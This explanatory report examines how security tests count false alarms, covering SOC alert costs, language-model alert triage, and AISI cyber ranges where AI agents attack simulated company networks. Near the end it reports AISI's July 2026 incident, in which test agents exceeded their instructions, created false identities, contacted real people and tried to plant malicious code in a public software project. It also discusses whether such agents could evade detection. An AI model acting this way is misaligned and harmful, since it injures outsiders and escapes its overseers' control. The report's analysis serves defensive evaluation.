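This distinction may explain why SOC staff in an earlier interview study did not consider false positives a serious problem. They may have been thinking only of faulty alerts. MITRE's tests count both kinds as false positives, and most of the harmless actions in Protection Test 6 would be benign triggers at a real company. Both kinds take time to read, but they need different remedies. A vendor can correct a faulty rule for all its customers, but dealing with benign triggers takes knowledge that only the customer has, such as what the furniture seller calls its tables.

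*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined which rule designs create needless work at a SOC. It identifies rules that don't limit repeated alerts, and rules that don't separate successful attacks from failed ones, as significant causes. Rules that match a general characteristic also added work. The paper found that a SOC could apply better design principles and reduce its workload without losing coverage.

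### Storage is cheap and reading is expensive

Forrester used the alert counts from MITRE's 2024 round to estimate what a company would pay to bring the alerts into its SIEM. It assumed a price of $0.30 per gigabyte, one kilobyte per alert, and a LockBit ransomware attack on 10,000 endpoints. A product's alerts would cost between $0.006 for the lowest alert count and $471.192 for the highest.

A gigabyte holds a million one-kilobyte alerts, so these prices imply the following counts:

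$0.006 ÷ $0.30 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 alerts per endpoint

$471.192 ÷ $0.30 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 157,000 alerts per endpoint

Even $471 is a small bill for an attack on 10,000 computers, but reading the alerts would cost far more. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, the two alerts from one endpoint take ten minutes, and the 157,000 alerts take about 13,000 hours, or more than six working years. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, reading one alert costs about $4.17, roughly 14 million times as much as storing it.

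Nobody would read all of these alerts, and a company with 10,000 encrypted computers would already know that something was wrong. Forrester's Allie Mellen told ITSPmagazine that the calculation covers only the cost of bringing alerts into the SIEM, because the other costs were difficult to quantify. She said nobody could go through 5,000 alerts in a day. At five minutes each, that would take 52 analysts. She asked vendors why their counts were so high, and most replied that the less severe alerts were only informational and did not appear on the main screen. Some products still raised thousands of alerts even when those were excluded.

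At five minutes per alert and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the invented network's 1,019 daily alerts would keep more than ten analysts busy full time. At a rate of 0.001%, one analyst could read all 29 daily alerts in under two and a half hours.

### Can a language model read them instead?

Analysts already use language models, though often for smaller jobs that leave the decision about an alert to the analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They most often asked it to explain a command (31%) or to write and edit text (22%).

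Results vary widely when a model decides which alerts are real. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent investigated 794 alerts, kept 97.1% of the real ones and rejected 73.4% of the false ones. The paper estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure keep 85–90% and reject 70–80%, but those figures come from general SOC data, not from people working through the same alerts. In a simulation from Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model removed 90% of false positives but also discarded 31–44% of the attacks it was shown.

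If these rates held on the invented network, the agent in *SIR-Bench* would reduce 19 true alerts and 1,000 false ones to 18 true and 266 false. Canale's model would leave 11 to 13 true alerts and 100 false ones. The second queue would take less than half as long to read, but the SOC would lose about a third of its true alerts.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, looked at why models close real alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity, which included an attack, and had GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alerts by searching the logs. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work. The best missed 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

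The model often dismissed an alert as harmless because a search found nothing. When none of its searches found any records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own work didn't help. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

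Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts.

That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web server errors, and neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying the other methods' mistakes on the same alerts. The result is therefore weak evidence that AIDA could handle alerts that are hard to tell apart, and it makes the other five methods' failures look worse.

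Analysts who review alerts dismiss some real attacks along with the false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a SOC whose analysts judge 90% of real attacks correctly. When they review every alert instead of 12% of them, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. These numbers follow from the assumed accuracy and are not measurements.

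### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card records from Target, along with personal information on as many as 110 million customers. A few months earlier, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system made by FireEye.

According to Banker & Tradesman's *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach*, security staff in Bangalore found FireEye alerts from 30 November and notified Target's team in Minneapolis. They found more from 2 December. The alert had been picked out of the queue and reviewed, but the Minneapolis team did not act on it. The theft affected people who shopped at Target between 27 November and 18 December, so a prompt response could have cut it short.

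FireEye's system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Alahmadi and colleagues report that Target's security staff had disabled this feature. They say this is common because false positives have made SOCs wary of automatic decisions that could disrupt the business.

Much of this story comes from one Bloomberg Businessweek article, which the Star Tribune notes relied on mostly unnamed sources. A Senate committee's staff report also concluded that Target had failed to respond to multiple automated warnings. But according to Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014), the staff used information that was already public, so their report isn't independent confirmation. Better support comes from Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014), which quotes Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, telling the committee that the company was "asking hard questions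 regarding the judgments that were made at that time". The accounts don't establish why the Minneapolis team made those judgments. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team may have been sceptical of the new system.

The breach of another retailer, Neiman Marcus, is linked more directly to false positives. Dissent (2014) recalls in *Target ignored its own warning system* that the intruders set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored as false positives.

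### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes a phone and video app that it says 600,000 companies use. In March 2023, intruders got malicious code into an official update. SentinelOne's product began to flag the app on 22 March, and customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum the same day. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023) reports that the company did nothing about the alerts for a week.

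Some customers also dismissed the alerts. Kowatek's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action*, a reworded copy of Goodin's article, describes users who blamed a glitch in SentinelOne's product and created exceptions so the app could keep running. When 3CX's support team joined the discussion the following Tuesday, it told a customer to contact SentinelOne.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, denied that the company had ignored the alerts. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his comments to The Register. He said his team had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs. The scan found no threat, so they considered the alert a false positive, which he said was not unusual for apps of this kind. They checked again a few days later and got the same result. Galea said they understood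 the extent of the breach only when CrowdStrike gave them the details.

Galea's account is believable, and the check was a reasonable first step. But antivirus scanners mostly recognize malware that someone has already identified, so a new update from a trusted company would probably scan clean whether or not it was malicious. The clean scan was weak evidence that the alert was false, like an empty log search, and the second scan added little to the first. The number of customers reporting the same alert was also ambiguous, since both a faulty detection rule and a compromised update would produce it. Someone had to examine what the app was doing to determine which it was.

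### The cost of a wrongful block

In *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack*, Palo Alto Networks says its product blocked the 3CX update, and that customers' call centres stopped working and angry support requests came in. Its researchers took almost a day to work out what the product had detected, and some customers overrode the block in the meantime. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but it shows that a correct block can disrupt customers' work as much as a mistaken one until someone confirms it is correct.

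The harm from a wrongful block depends on what it stops. Suppose a product on the invented network wrongly blocks ten actions a day. If each block delays one employee by half an hour, the company loses five hours of work. But if one block stops a program for an hour, and 200 call centre staff can't work without it, the company loses 200 hours, plus the calls they couldn't answer. Wrongful blocks also tend to come in groups, because a mistaken rule can block the same program on every computer that runs it.

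Administrators can measure this risk before they accept it. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes Microsoft's advice to start every new rule in audit mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but lets it run. Administrators watch the false positives for 30 days and add exceptions for legitimate business programs before they switch on blocking.

Prinos and Brush ran repeated simulated attacks against eight machines protected by Microsoft's product. When they didn't clear the alerts from earlier runs, the product rated the machines as high-risk, then automatically isolated them and locked user accounts, which the researchers had to unlock by hand. In a company that leaves false alerts open, the same build-up might lock out an employee who has done nothing wrong.

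Audit mode has its own drawbacks. The new rule stops no attacks during the trial, and every exception leaves a program that an intruder might be able to misuse. A month-long trial may also miss a program that a company runs only once a quarter, so the rule could first block it by mistake weeks after going live.

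## How do other security tests count false alarms?

In 1998, more than two decades before MITRE counted false alarms, testers working for the US military agency DARPA plotted detections against false alarms per day. Today the commercial laboratories SE Labs and AV-Comparatives test products on harmless activity as well as on attacks. One combines the two results, and the other reports them separately.

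### DARPA's imitation air base

DARPA had funded several intrusion detection systems and wanted to compare them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built a test network that imitated the traffic of an Air Force base with hundreds of users. Programs simulated the users by sending email, browsing websites and logging in to other machines. The laboratory recorded nine weeks of traffic containing more than 300 attacks. Six research groups trained their systems on the first seven weeks, in which the attacks were labelled, and then had to find the attacks in the last two.

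Synthetic traffic let the testers tell which alarms were false. A recording of a real network may contain intrusions that nobody has noticed, so a tester can't be sure that an alarm is false. On the simulated base, all traffic was harmless except the attacks that Lincoln Laboratory launched.

*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) reported that at ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the kinds of attack that had appeared in their training data, and did much worse on new kinds. The 1999 evaluation added Windows NT machines and gave the groups two weeks of attack-free training traffic so their systems could learn what was normal. Comparing systems at the same number of false alarms prevented differences in sensitivity from distorting the results, which could happen in MITRE's early rounds.

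John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University criticised both evaluations in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). His main objection to the synthetic traffic was that Lincoln Laboratory had not shown it would cause as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry many malformed packets and odd exchanges from faulty software, and some of these look like attacks. If the synthetic traffic had too few of these, the systems would raise fewer false alarms on it than on a real base's network.

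McHugh also objected to counting false alarms per day, because the count depends on the amount of traffic. A system that raises ten false alarms on 100,000 connections would raise 1,000 on ten million at the same false-positive rate.

His criticism showed that the false-alarm figures were unverified, not that they were wrong. Mahoney and Chan (2003) provided stronger evidence by finding simulation artefacts in the 1999 traffic that could make some detectors look better than they were. The harmless activity in MITRE's lab may have the same problem.

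### SE Labs: points for leaving software alone

SE Labs, a London company, gives products points both for stopping attacks and for leaving legitimate software alone. For SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), which covers April to June, it exposed six products to 100 attacks and 100 legitimate applications and websites. It awards points for each attack as follows:

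| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| The product detects the attack | +1 |
| It blocks the attack before any harm starts | +2 |
| It stops the attack after it has started | +1 |
| It removes all significant traces | +1 |
| The attack compromises the machine | −5 |

The maximum is 400 points, or four per attack. For targeted attacks, in which a human tester tries to take over the machine, the penalty grows from one point to five as the tester gets further.

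For each legitimate program, SE Labs multiplies two numbers. The interaction rating is 2 if the product lets the program install without bothering the user and −2 if it blocks the program as malicious. Asking the user to decide usually earns something in between. The prevalence rating runs from 1 for an obscure program to 5 for one as popular as Microsoft Word. A product that quietly allows a program of medium prevalence therefore earns:

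2 × 3 = 6 points

If it blocked the same program as malicious, it would get −6.

All six products earned the maximum of 680 points for legitimate software, but the report's breakdown by prevalence implies a maximum of 640. Its appendix also lists an ESET product that was not among the six, so parts of it may come from another test.

SE Labs adds a product's score on attacks to its score on legitimate software. Microsoft's product failed to stop two targeted attacks and scored 384 out of 400 on attacks, or 96%. It also earned all 680 points for legitimate software, so its total was 1,064 out of 1,080, which rounds to 99%. Legitimate software makes up 63% of the available points, so when every product handles it perfectly, differences in attack scores shrink in the combined percentage.

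The result for legitimate software is good, but even with no mistakes on 100 independent items, the false-positive rate could still be about 3%. The items are also easier than MITRE's harmless actions in one respect, because many come from well-known developers. Simon Edwards, who runs SE Labs, writes that blocking every administrative tool, script or remote connection would make normal work impossible. A test of applications and websites doesn't show how well a product handles an administrator who uses such tools, scripts and connections together.

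SE Labs' new programme, PIVOT, follows complete attacks by known threat groups. CrowdStrike and Sophos have joined it. Poireault reports that testing began in July 2026 and that results should appear in January 2027. In its account of the pilot, SE Labs gives false-positive testing an "important supporting role".

PIVOT's other rules may do as much to limit false alarms. In its launch statement, SE Labs says it encourages vendors to submit settings like those of typical customers, forbids artificial ones and does not tell vendors when attacks will come. These rules would make it harder for a vendor to use a very sensitive setting that no customer could tolerate. Until the results are published, nobody can tell how much a false alarm will count against a product.

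### AV-Comparatives: false alarms in dollars

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026) announced in September that 11 of 14 products had passed its Endpoint Prevention and Response test. Each product faced 50 attack scenarios that ran from a phishing email to data theft, and needed a combined score of at least 92% to pass. The laboratory named only the products that passed.

The announcement doesn't mention false alarms, but AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) explains how the laboratory penalized them a year earlier. The 92% threshold applies to the average of two scores, one for stopping and reporting attacks and one for reporting them, with more credit for acting early. False alarms don't lower this average, but they raise the product's estimated five-year cost for a company with 5,000 computers, and a product can fail if that cost is too high.

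To find false alarms, testers open harmless programs, scripts and documents, visit clean websites and run administrators' tools. AV-Comparatives charges for mistakes in units of $1.76 million:

| Harmless scenarios affected | Units for wrongful blocks | Units for wrongful alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2–3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 4–5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5+ | 20 | 15 |

In the published rules, the last two groups both include five. A product with one wrongful block and one wrongful alert has two affected scenarios, so it incurs 5 + 3.75 = 8.75 units, or $15.4 million.

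The laboratory also penalises products for delaying users' work. Some products make the user wait while the vendor's servers analyse an unfamiliar file. A delay of less than two minutes carries no penalty, one of six to ten minutes adds 2.5 units, and one of more than 20 minutes adds ten units and rules out certification. No product received a penalty for delays in 2025.

False alarms did change the order of products by cost. ESET's product had a response score of 98.0%, compared with 95.7% for Check Point's. But ESET's product raised wrongful alerts in two or three harmless scenarios, while Check Point's raised none. AV-Comparatives put the five-year cost per computer at $2,132 for ESET and $1,620 for Check Point. By its rules, the wrongful alerts account for $1,320 of ESET's figure:

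3.75 × $1,760,000 ÷ 5,000 = $1,320

The exact size of these charges is hard to justify. AV-Comparatives took a 2015 estimate that a company wastes $1.3 million a year on erroneous security intelligence, adjusted it for inflation, and charges the whole amount for a single wrongful block. Wrongful alerts in two scenarios cost $6.6 million, more than the $4.4 million charged for a complete breach. One mistake in a short test may well represent many in a year of real use, but then the charge should depend on the share of harmless scenarios affected, not the number. A second wrongful alert also multiplies the charge by five, so one debatable case can change a product's position considerably.

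The same rules cover silent blocks, which MITRE's "Blocked" label doesn't distinguish from reported ones. To avoid a charge in the first phase of an attack, a product must both stop the attack and report it. If it does only one, AV-Comparatives charges 12.5% of the cost of a breach, or $550,000.

### AV-Comparatives: five secret scenarios

AV-Comparatives' EDR Detection Validation Test, run in March 2026, measures false alarms separately from attack detection. Testers turn off blocking and carry out a 14-step attack. They also run five harmless "signal-to-noise" scenarios that imitate routine administration. The laboratory argues that mixing the two would make it harder to see what a product had detected. From 2027, it may also count alerts about legitimate programs during the attack, which would bring the test closer to MITRE's 2024 design.

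AV-Comparatives keeps the harmless scenarios secret unless a product fails one. This stops vendors from preparing for them, but readers can't judge how hard the undisclosed ones were. *EDR Detection Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) describes the first scenario because Bitdefender's product failed it. In it, a user runs a PowerShell script to find out why a computer has trouble connecting to the internet. The script records disk use, running programs and network settings, contacts a few well-known Microsoft addresses and saves the results in a text file. Bitdefender's product combined several low-severity detections into an incident labelled a potential network breach. One detection concerned a program set to start at login, although the script made no such change.

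In a report of the same name, AV-Comparatives gives the results for a product from Sangfor, a Chinese vendor. The two products were quite different:

| | Bitdefender | Sangfor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps with an alert | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Attack steps with telemetry | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Harmless scenarios with an alert | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Alerts | 245 | 23 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2 |

Bitdefender's product first raised an alert at step 2, when the user opened the malicious file. Sangfor's did not raise one until step 7, when the intruder moved to a file server. By then, the intruder had set up a way back in and attacked a service account's password. An analyst using Sangfor's product could have found most of the earlier steps in the telemetry, but would have needed a reason to look.

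The five harmless scenarios are too few to show that Sangfor's product raises fewer false alarms. Even with no alert in any of them, its false-positive rate for such scenarios could be as high as 45%. Chance could easily explain the difference of one scenario, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the difference of seven attack steps.

Both products earned certification, which requires a product to show at least two-thirds of the attack steps through alerts or telemetry, connect events across several stages, and raise alerts in no more than three of the five harmless scenarios. A product that alerted on three harmless scenarios and recorded the attack as telemetry without alerting on it could still meet both numerical thresholds. MITRE stopped giving credit for telemetry in 2024, so the same product would score no detections in its evaluations.

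AV-Comparatives names only the products that pass. AV-Comparatives (2026) lists nine, but AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) says it tested seven products and certified nine, so the number of failures is unclear. A buyer can't tell whether an unlisted product raised too many false alarms, missed too much of the attack or never took part. The 2025 Endpoint Prevention and Response report was more informative because it published results for the two products that failed, under the names "Vendor A" and "Vendor B".

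### One score or separate counts?

The tests differ in both the harmless activity they use and the way they report mistakes:

| Test | Harmless activity | How false alarms appear |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, 1998–99 | Synthetic network traffic | Number per day, plotted against detections |
| SE Labs, 2026 | Applications and websites | Points, reported separately and in a total |
| AV-Comparatives' prevention test, 2025 rules | Files, websites and administrators' tools | Dollars added to the product's cost |
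| AV-Comparatives' detection test, 2026 | Five administrative scenarios | Separate result for each scenario |
| MITRE, 2024 | Actions carried out during an attack | False-positive rate and alert count |

A single score lets buyers rank products quickly, and it penalizes vendors for oversensitive settings even if buyers never read the details. But different mistakes can produce the same score. Microsoft's product got 1,064 points from SE Labs after failing to stop two targeted attacks. Suppose another product stopped every attack perfectly but blocked one popular program, with a prevalence rating of 4, as malicious. It would get −8 points for that program instead of 8, and its total would also be 1,064.

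Whoever sets the weights decides how those mistakes compare. SE Labs acknowledges that its attack ratings reflect its own opinion and invites readers to create their own ratings from the raw results. This is good advice because the right weights depend on how often a company is attacked and how many staff it has for reading alerts. A hospital that can't tolerate having its software blocked may need different weights from a bank with analysts on duty all night.

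Separate counts let each of them do this calculation, though it takes more work, and a vendor can still advertise only the better number. SE Labs and AV-Comparatives reduce the problem by publishing the component results beside the total. A pass mark gives less information than a numerical score. For example, a company with nobody to search telemetry would probably learn of the March attack much sooner from Bitdefender's product than from Sangfor's, but both have the same "Certified" label.

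## Do tests of AI intruders record whether anyone would have noticed?

Most tests of AI intruders do not record whether anyone would have noticed. MITRE and the commercial laboratories test the defender's product, so they record alerts. Researchers who test AI intruders usually want to know how capable the attacker is, so their main result is how far it got. Some of their test networks had no defences, and even the more realistic ones had no office workers and no analysts reading alerts.

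### The Last Ones: 32 steps with nobody watching

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network, and the attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the network has about 20 machines and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The AI model starts with access to the network and works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next without human help.

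In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, which means the seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

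These rates are rough because each comes from only ten attempts. Six successes in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. The rates also don't measure detection. An attempt that stalls after 18 steps counts as incomplete, but in a real company the intruder would still be deep in the network, possibly unnoticed.

In April, AISI said its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. It therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Its May post calls the ranges "small, undefended enterprise networks".

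Even a small chance of discovery at each step would substantially lower the completion rate over 32 steps. Suppose the defenders have an independent 2% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at every step. Then 0.98³², or about 52%, of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end, so a completion rate of 60% would fall to 31%. With a 5% chance per step, the completion rate would fall to 12%. These chances are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from the results of The Last Ones.

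The missing penalty may also change how the attacker behaves. A model that isn't penalized for setting off alerts has no reason to avoid them, so it might scan every machine at once when a slower search would do. If AISI installed an EDR product and counted its alerts, the count could overstate how visible the same model would be when told to stay hidden. But staying hidden takes extra work and rules out some methods, so a model told to do so might complete fewer attacks. A tester therefore can't combine the completion rate from a run where the model ignored alerts with the alert count from a run where it tried to hide, and has to measure both in the same runs to judge whether the model can succeed unnoticed.

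### Zero Energy: endpoint protection without a SOC

AISI was considering adding defences to its ranges by February 2025. In a talk that month, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised earlier hacking puzzles for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described ranges with defensive tools. In April 2026, AISI said future work would use ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. In July, AISI still listed active defenders, defensive tools and alert penalties among the features its ranges lacked.

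Zero Energy, a later range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, partly addresses this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it ran automated endpoint protection but had no SOC and no incident response by humans or AI.

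Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this simulation is at least 78%, at 95% confidence.

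The endpoint protection evidently did not stop the attacks, but the completion rates, running times and costs don't show whether it raised alerts. There was no SOC, so nobody would have read any alerts.

The running times give some idea of how long a SOC would have had to react. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, an analyst cut off a compromised server about three and a half hours after the intruder logged in, which would have been soon enough in either case. But that centre's staff discovered most attacks during the working day. If a 15.4-hour attack began when the staff went home at 5 p.m., it would be over by 8:30 the next morning, and a 42.6-hour attack would fit into a weekend. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI also says that a real attacker would need to "avoid or outpace any detection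 or security team". The comparison is loose, because the running time also depends on the computers that run the model.

A configuration error in the range let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended, so they could skip the attacks on outward-facing machines that might have given defenders their first warning. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate, so even a full count of alerts would not have produced a realistic false-positive rate.

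Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He is right, and the results are also not evidence that such a team would have noticed the model. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test had no security operations team, which makes it more realistic for a company that has endpoint protection but nobody to read its alerts.

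### Ranges with simulated defenders

Some academic ranges do have a defender. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight networks with 156 machines in total. Some of the networks have defences, including antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoy systems that employees have no reason to use. In selected ranges, an AI agent plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins or noisy scans. The best of the six AI systems tested, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks.

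Liu and colleagues found that the attacking agents repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in logs, which could have exposed them to real defenders. A honeypot alert is usually strong evidence of an intruder, because harmless visits to honeypots are rare. But the paper's main results don't include the number of alerts, the time of the first one or how often the simulated defender reacted. The score depends on how many machines the agent took over, so being noticed lowers it only if the defender's reaction hinders the agent.

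The study does help show what an intruder does after being blocked, which MITRE's protection tests leave open. When antivirus software deleted a program that gave an agent control of a web server, agents could alter the program and quickly regain control. Liu and colleagues infer that simply blocking known malicious files is often not enough against AI agents.

Of the 156 machines in the networks, 113 lay outside the intended path of attack, and the agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. These harmless machines test the attacker's judgement but do little to test the defender's, because a machine that nobody works on gives the defender few chances to raise a false alarm. A defender agent that responded to every failed login would catch some intruders, but at a real company it would also disrupt anyone who mistyped a password. The range has no employees, so the agent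 would face no penalty for such mistakes.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same infrastructure with and without AI defenders. The researchers first ran their attacking agent in training networks without defenders, where it compromised every machine. They then added defender agents to other networks, using three increasingly sophisticated strategies, and measured how much the attacker's success changed. Some of the scenarios came from a company that supplies cyber ranges to military and government customers and had never been public, so the attacking model was unlikely to have seen a solution in training.

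This design isolates the effect of having a defender, which AISI's results can't do. But a drop in the attacker's success doesn't prove that the defender noticed anything. Prinos and Brush describe these defenders as hardening the network with open-source security tools. An agent that closes an unused service or replaces a weak password can stop an attack without learning that one was under way. Finding out whether it noticed requires a record of what it concluded about the activity it saw.

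### Microsoft Defender against an automated attacker

In their June 2026 study, Prinos and Brush used NodeZero, an automated tool that companies run to test their own defences, to attack eight machines running Microsoft Defender XDR. NodeZero carried out 20 attacks over nine days, and between attacks one of two AI models adjusted Defender's settings. The comparison of the models was only a trial, and Prinos and Brush consider the lessons about measurement their main contribution.

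Both authors work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero and benefits if customers believe their EDR product needs regular testing. They also switched off Microsoft's cloud-based protection to keep its updates from affecting the results, which may have made Defender look weaker than it would be for a customer. These are good reasons to be careful about judging Defender by this study, but they matter less for its account of why Defender's records are hard to use in a test.

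The first difficulty is that Microsoft designed those records for analysts. For some rules, Defender logs a given program at most once an hour, which keeps the log short but makes it impossible to count attacks. One such rule looks for programs that steal passwords from Windows' memory. NodeZero tried to do this 370 times and the rule fired 55 times, which is a detection rate of 15% if taken at face value.

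But a standard Windows service program had set off 38 of the 55 events, and software belonging to Microsoft's cloud had set off another four. That leaves at most 13 that could concern the attack:

13 ÷ 370 ≈ 3.5% of the attempts

13 ÷ 55 ≈ 24% precision

Elsewhere, Prinos and Brush say that all the events came from harmless system activity, which would reduce both figures to zero. But a single log entry can represent many actions within an hour, so the rule may have caught more than the log shows.

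The researchers had not planned any harmless activity, and nobody was using the machines. Even so, background tasks rather than the attacker caused most of one rule's alerts. A tester who assumed that every alert during an attack was about the attack would have counted these false alarms as detections.

The paper also reports detections for 96–100% of the events in the runs before any change of settings. But one of those runs has 3,479 events, and NodeZero logged only about 2,388 actions in the whole experiment, so many of the events must have come from somewhere else, presumably Defender's own records. A detection rate calculated largely from events the product itself reported will be close to 100% no matter how many attacker actions the product missed.

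NodeZero's log provided a partial check from the attacker's side. It listed 15 actions that failed because something stopped them from running. Defender's records contained no matching block for two of the 15.

It was also hard to tell what had caused a block. In the 16 attacks that followed a change of settings, the rules chosen by the AI models accounted for 51 of 4,758 blocks, or about 1%. Defender's automatic response system, which the models could not control, made the rest. It acted almost entirely against the first user account NodeZero had broken into, and not against the other accounts NodeZero used. With a different starting account, the totals might have been very different. A test with human analysts would face a similar problem, because the product might isolate a machine before anyone had read an alert.

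Defender's behaviour also changed from one attack to the next. On 18 May, its automatic response blocked 111 actions in a run with no rules from the AI models. Two days later, on the same machines with the same settings, it blocked 991. Defender shut down several attacks in a row so early that they produced almost no data, because alerts from earlier runs had not been cleared. After the researchers began clearing alerts and resetting risk ratings between attacks, it blocked 2 and 71 actions in the two starting runs that followed. New types of automatic block appeared during the nine days, so a change in the product may also have contributed.

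The order of the attacks can therefore affect the result. If a tester ran a loud attacker first and a quiet one second without clearing the alerts, Defender might stop the quiet one because of what the loud one had done. The quiet attacker would then look easier to notice than it was.

Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings apply to other EDR products or to attackers driven by a language model. Their study also included no human analysts, so it can't show how many of Defender's roughly 207,000 alerts anyone would have read.

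### Who noticed AISI's agents in July 2026?

Real incidents involve people who were not expecting an attack. AISI accidentally caused one in July 2026 while testing AI agents in a cyber range. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some of them began to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project.

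A person who maintained the project caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. AISI's own security team also noticed, through an alert on the morning of 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

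The unsanctioned behaviour began on Saturday 25 July, up to three days before the alert. By then, the agent had created false identities and tried to contact real people. AISI noticed too late to prevent the most serious attempt, which the maintainer noticed and stopped. AISI says the alert came from its general security monitoring, because it had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time.

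AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test, using automated scans and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Its account mentions only one alert, so the review probably uncovered most of these actions. Reviews like this are valuable because most incidents become known only when somebody notices them, so a list of known incidents can't show what share of intrusions goes unnoticed. AISI said it was also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

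The incident still doesn't provide a false-positive rate. Tor traffic is probably unusual on a government research network, so an alert about it would be strong evidence, but AISI does not say how often the same monitoring flagged harmless transfers.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added real-time monitoring of its evaluations, which should help it stop an agent that exceeds its instructions. This monitoring does not show whether a company would notice the same agent, because AISI's staff already know that an agent is running, while a company's SOC would first have to find it among ordinary users.

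### Four features compared

The table compares these tests with MITRE's 2024 round, in which human operators carried out the attacks. That round did measure false positives, but its results can't show how visible an AI intruder would be.

| Test | Detection tools | Benign activity | Human analysts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's The Last Ones, 2026 | None | None reported | None | None |
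| AISI's Zero Energy, 2026 | Automated endpoint protection | No real users | None | Unconfirmed |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Antivirus software and honeypots in some ranges | None reported | None reported; an AI defender in some ranges | None reported |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, 2026 | Open-source security tools | Unconfirmed | AI defenders instead | Unconfirmed |
| Prinos and Brush, 2026 | Microsoft Defender XDR | Only the machines' own background tasks | None | None |
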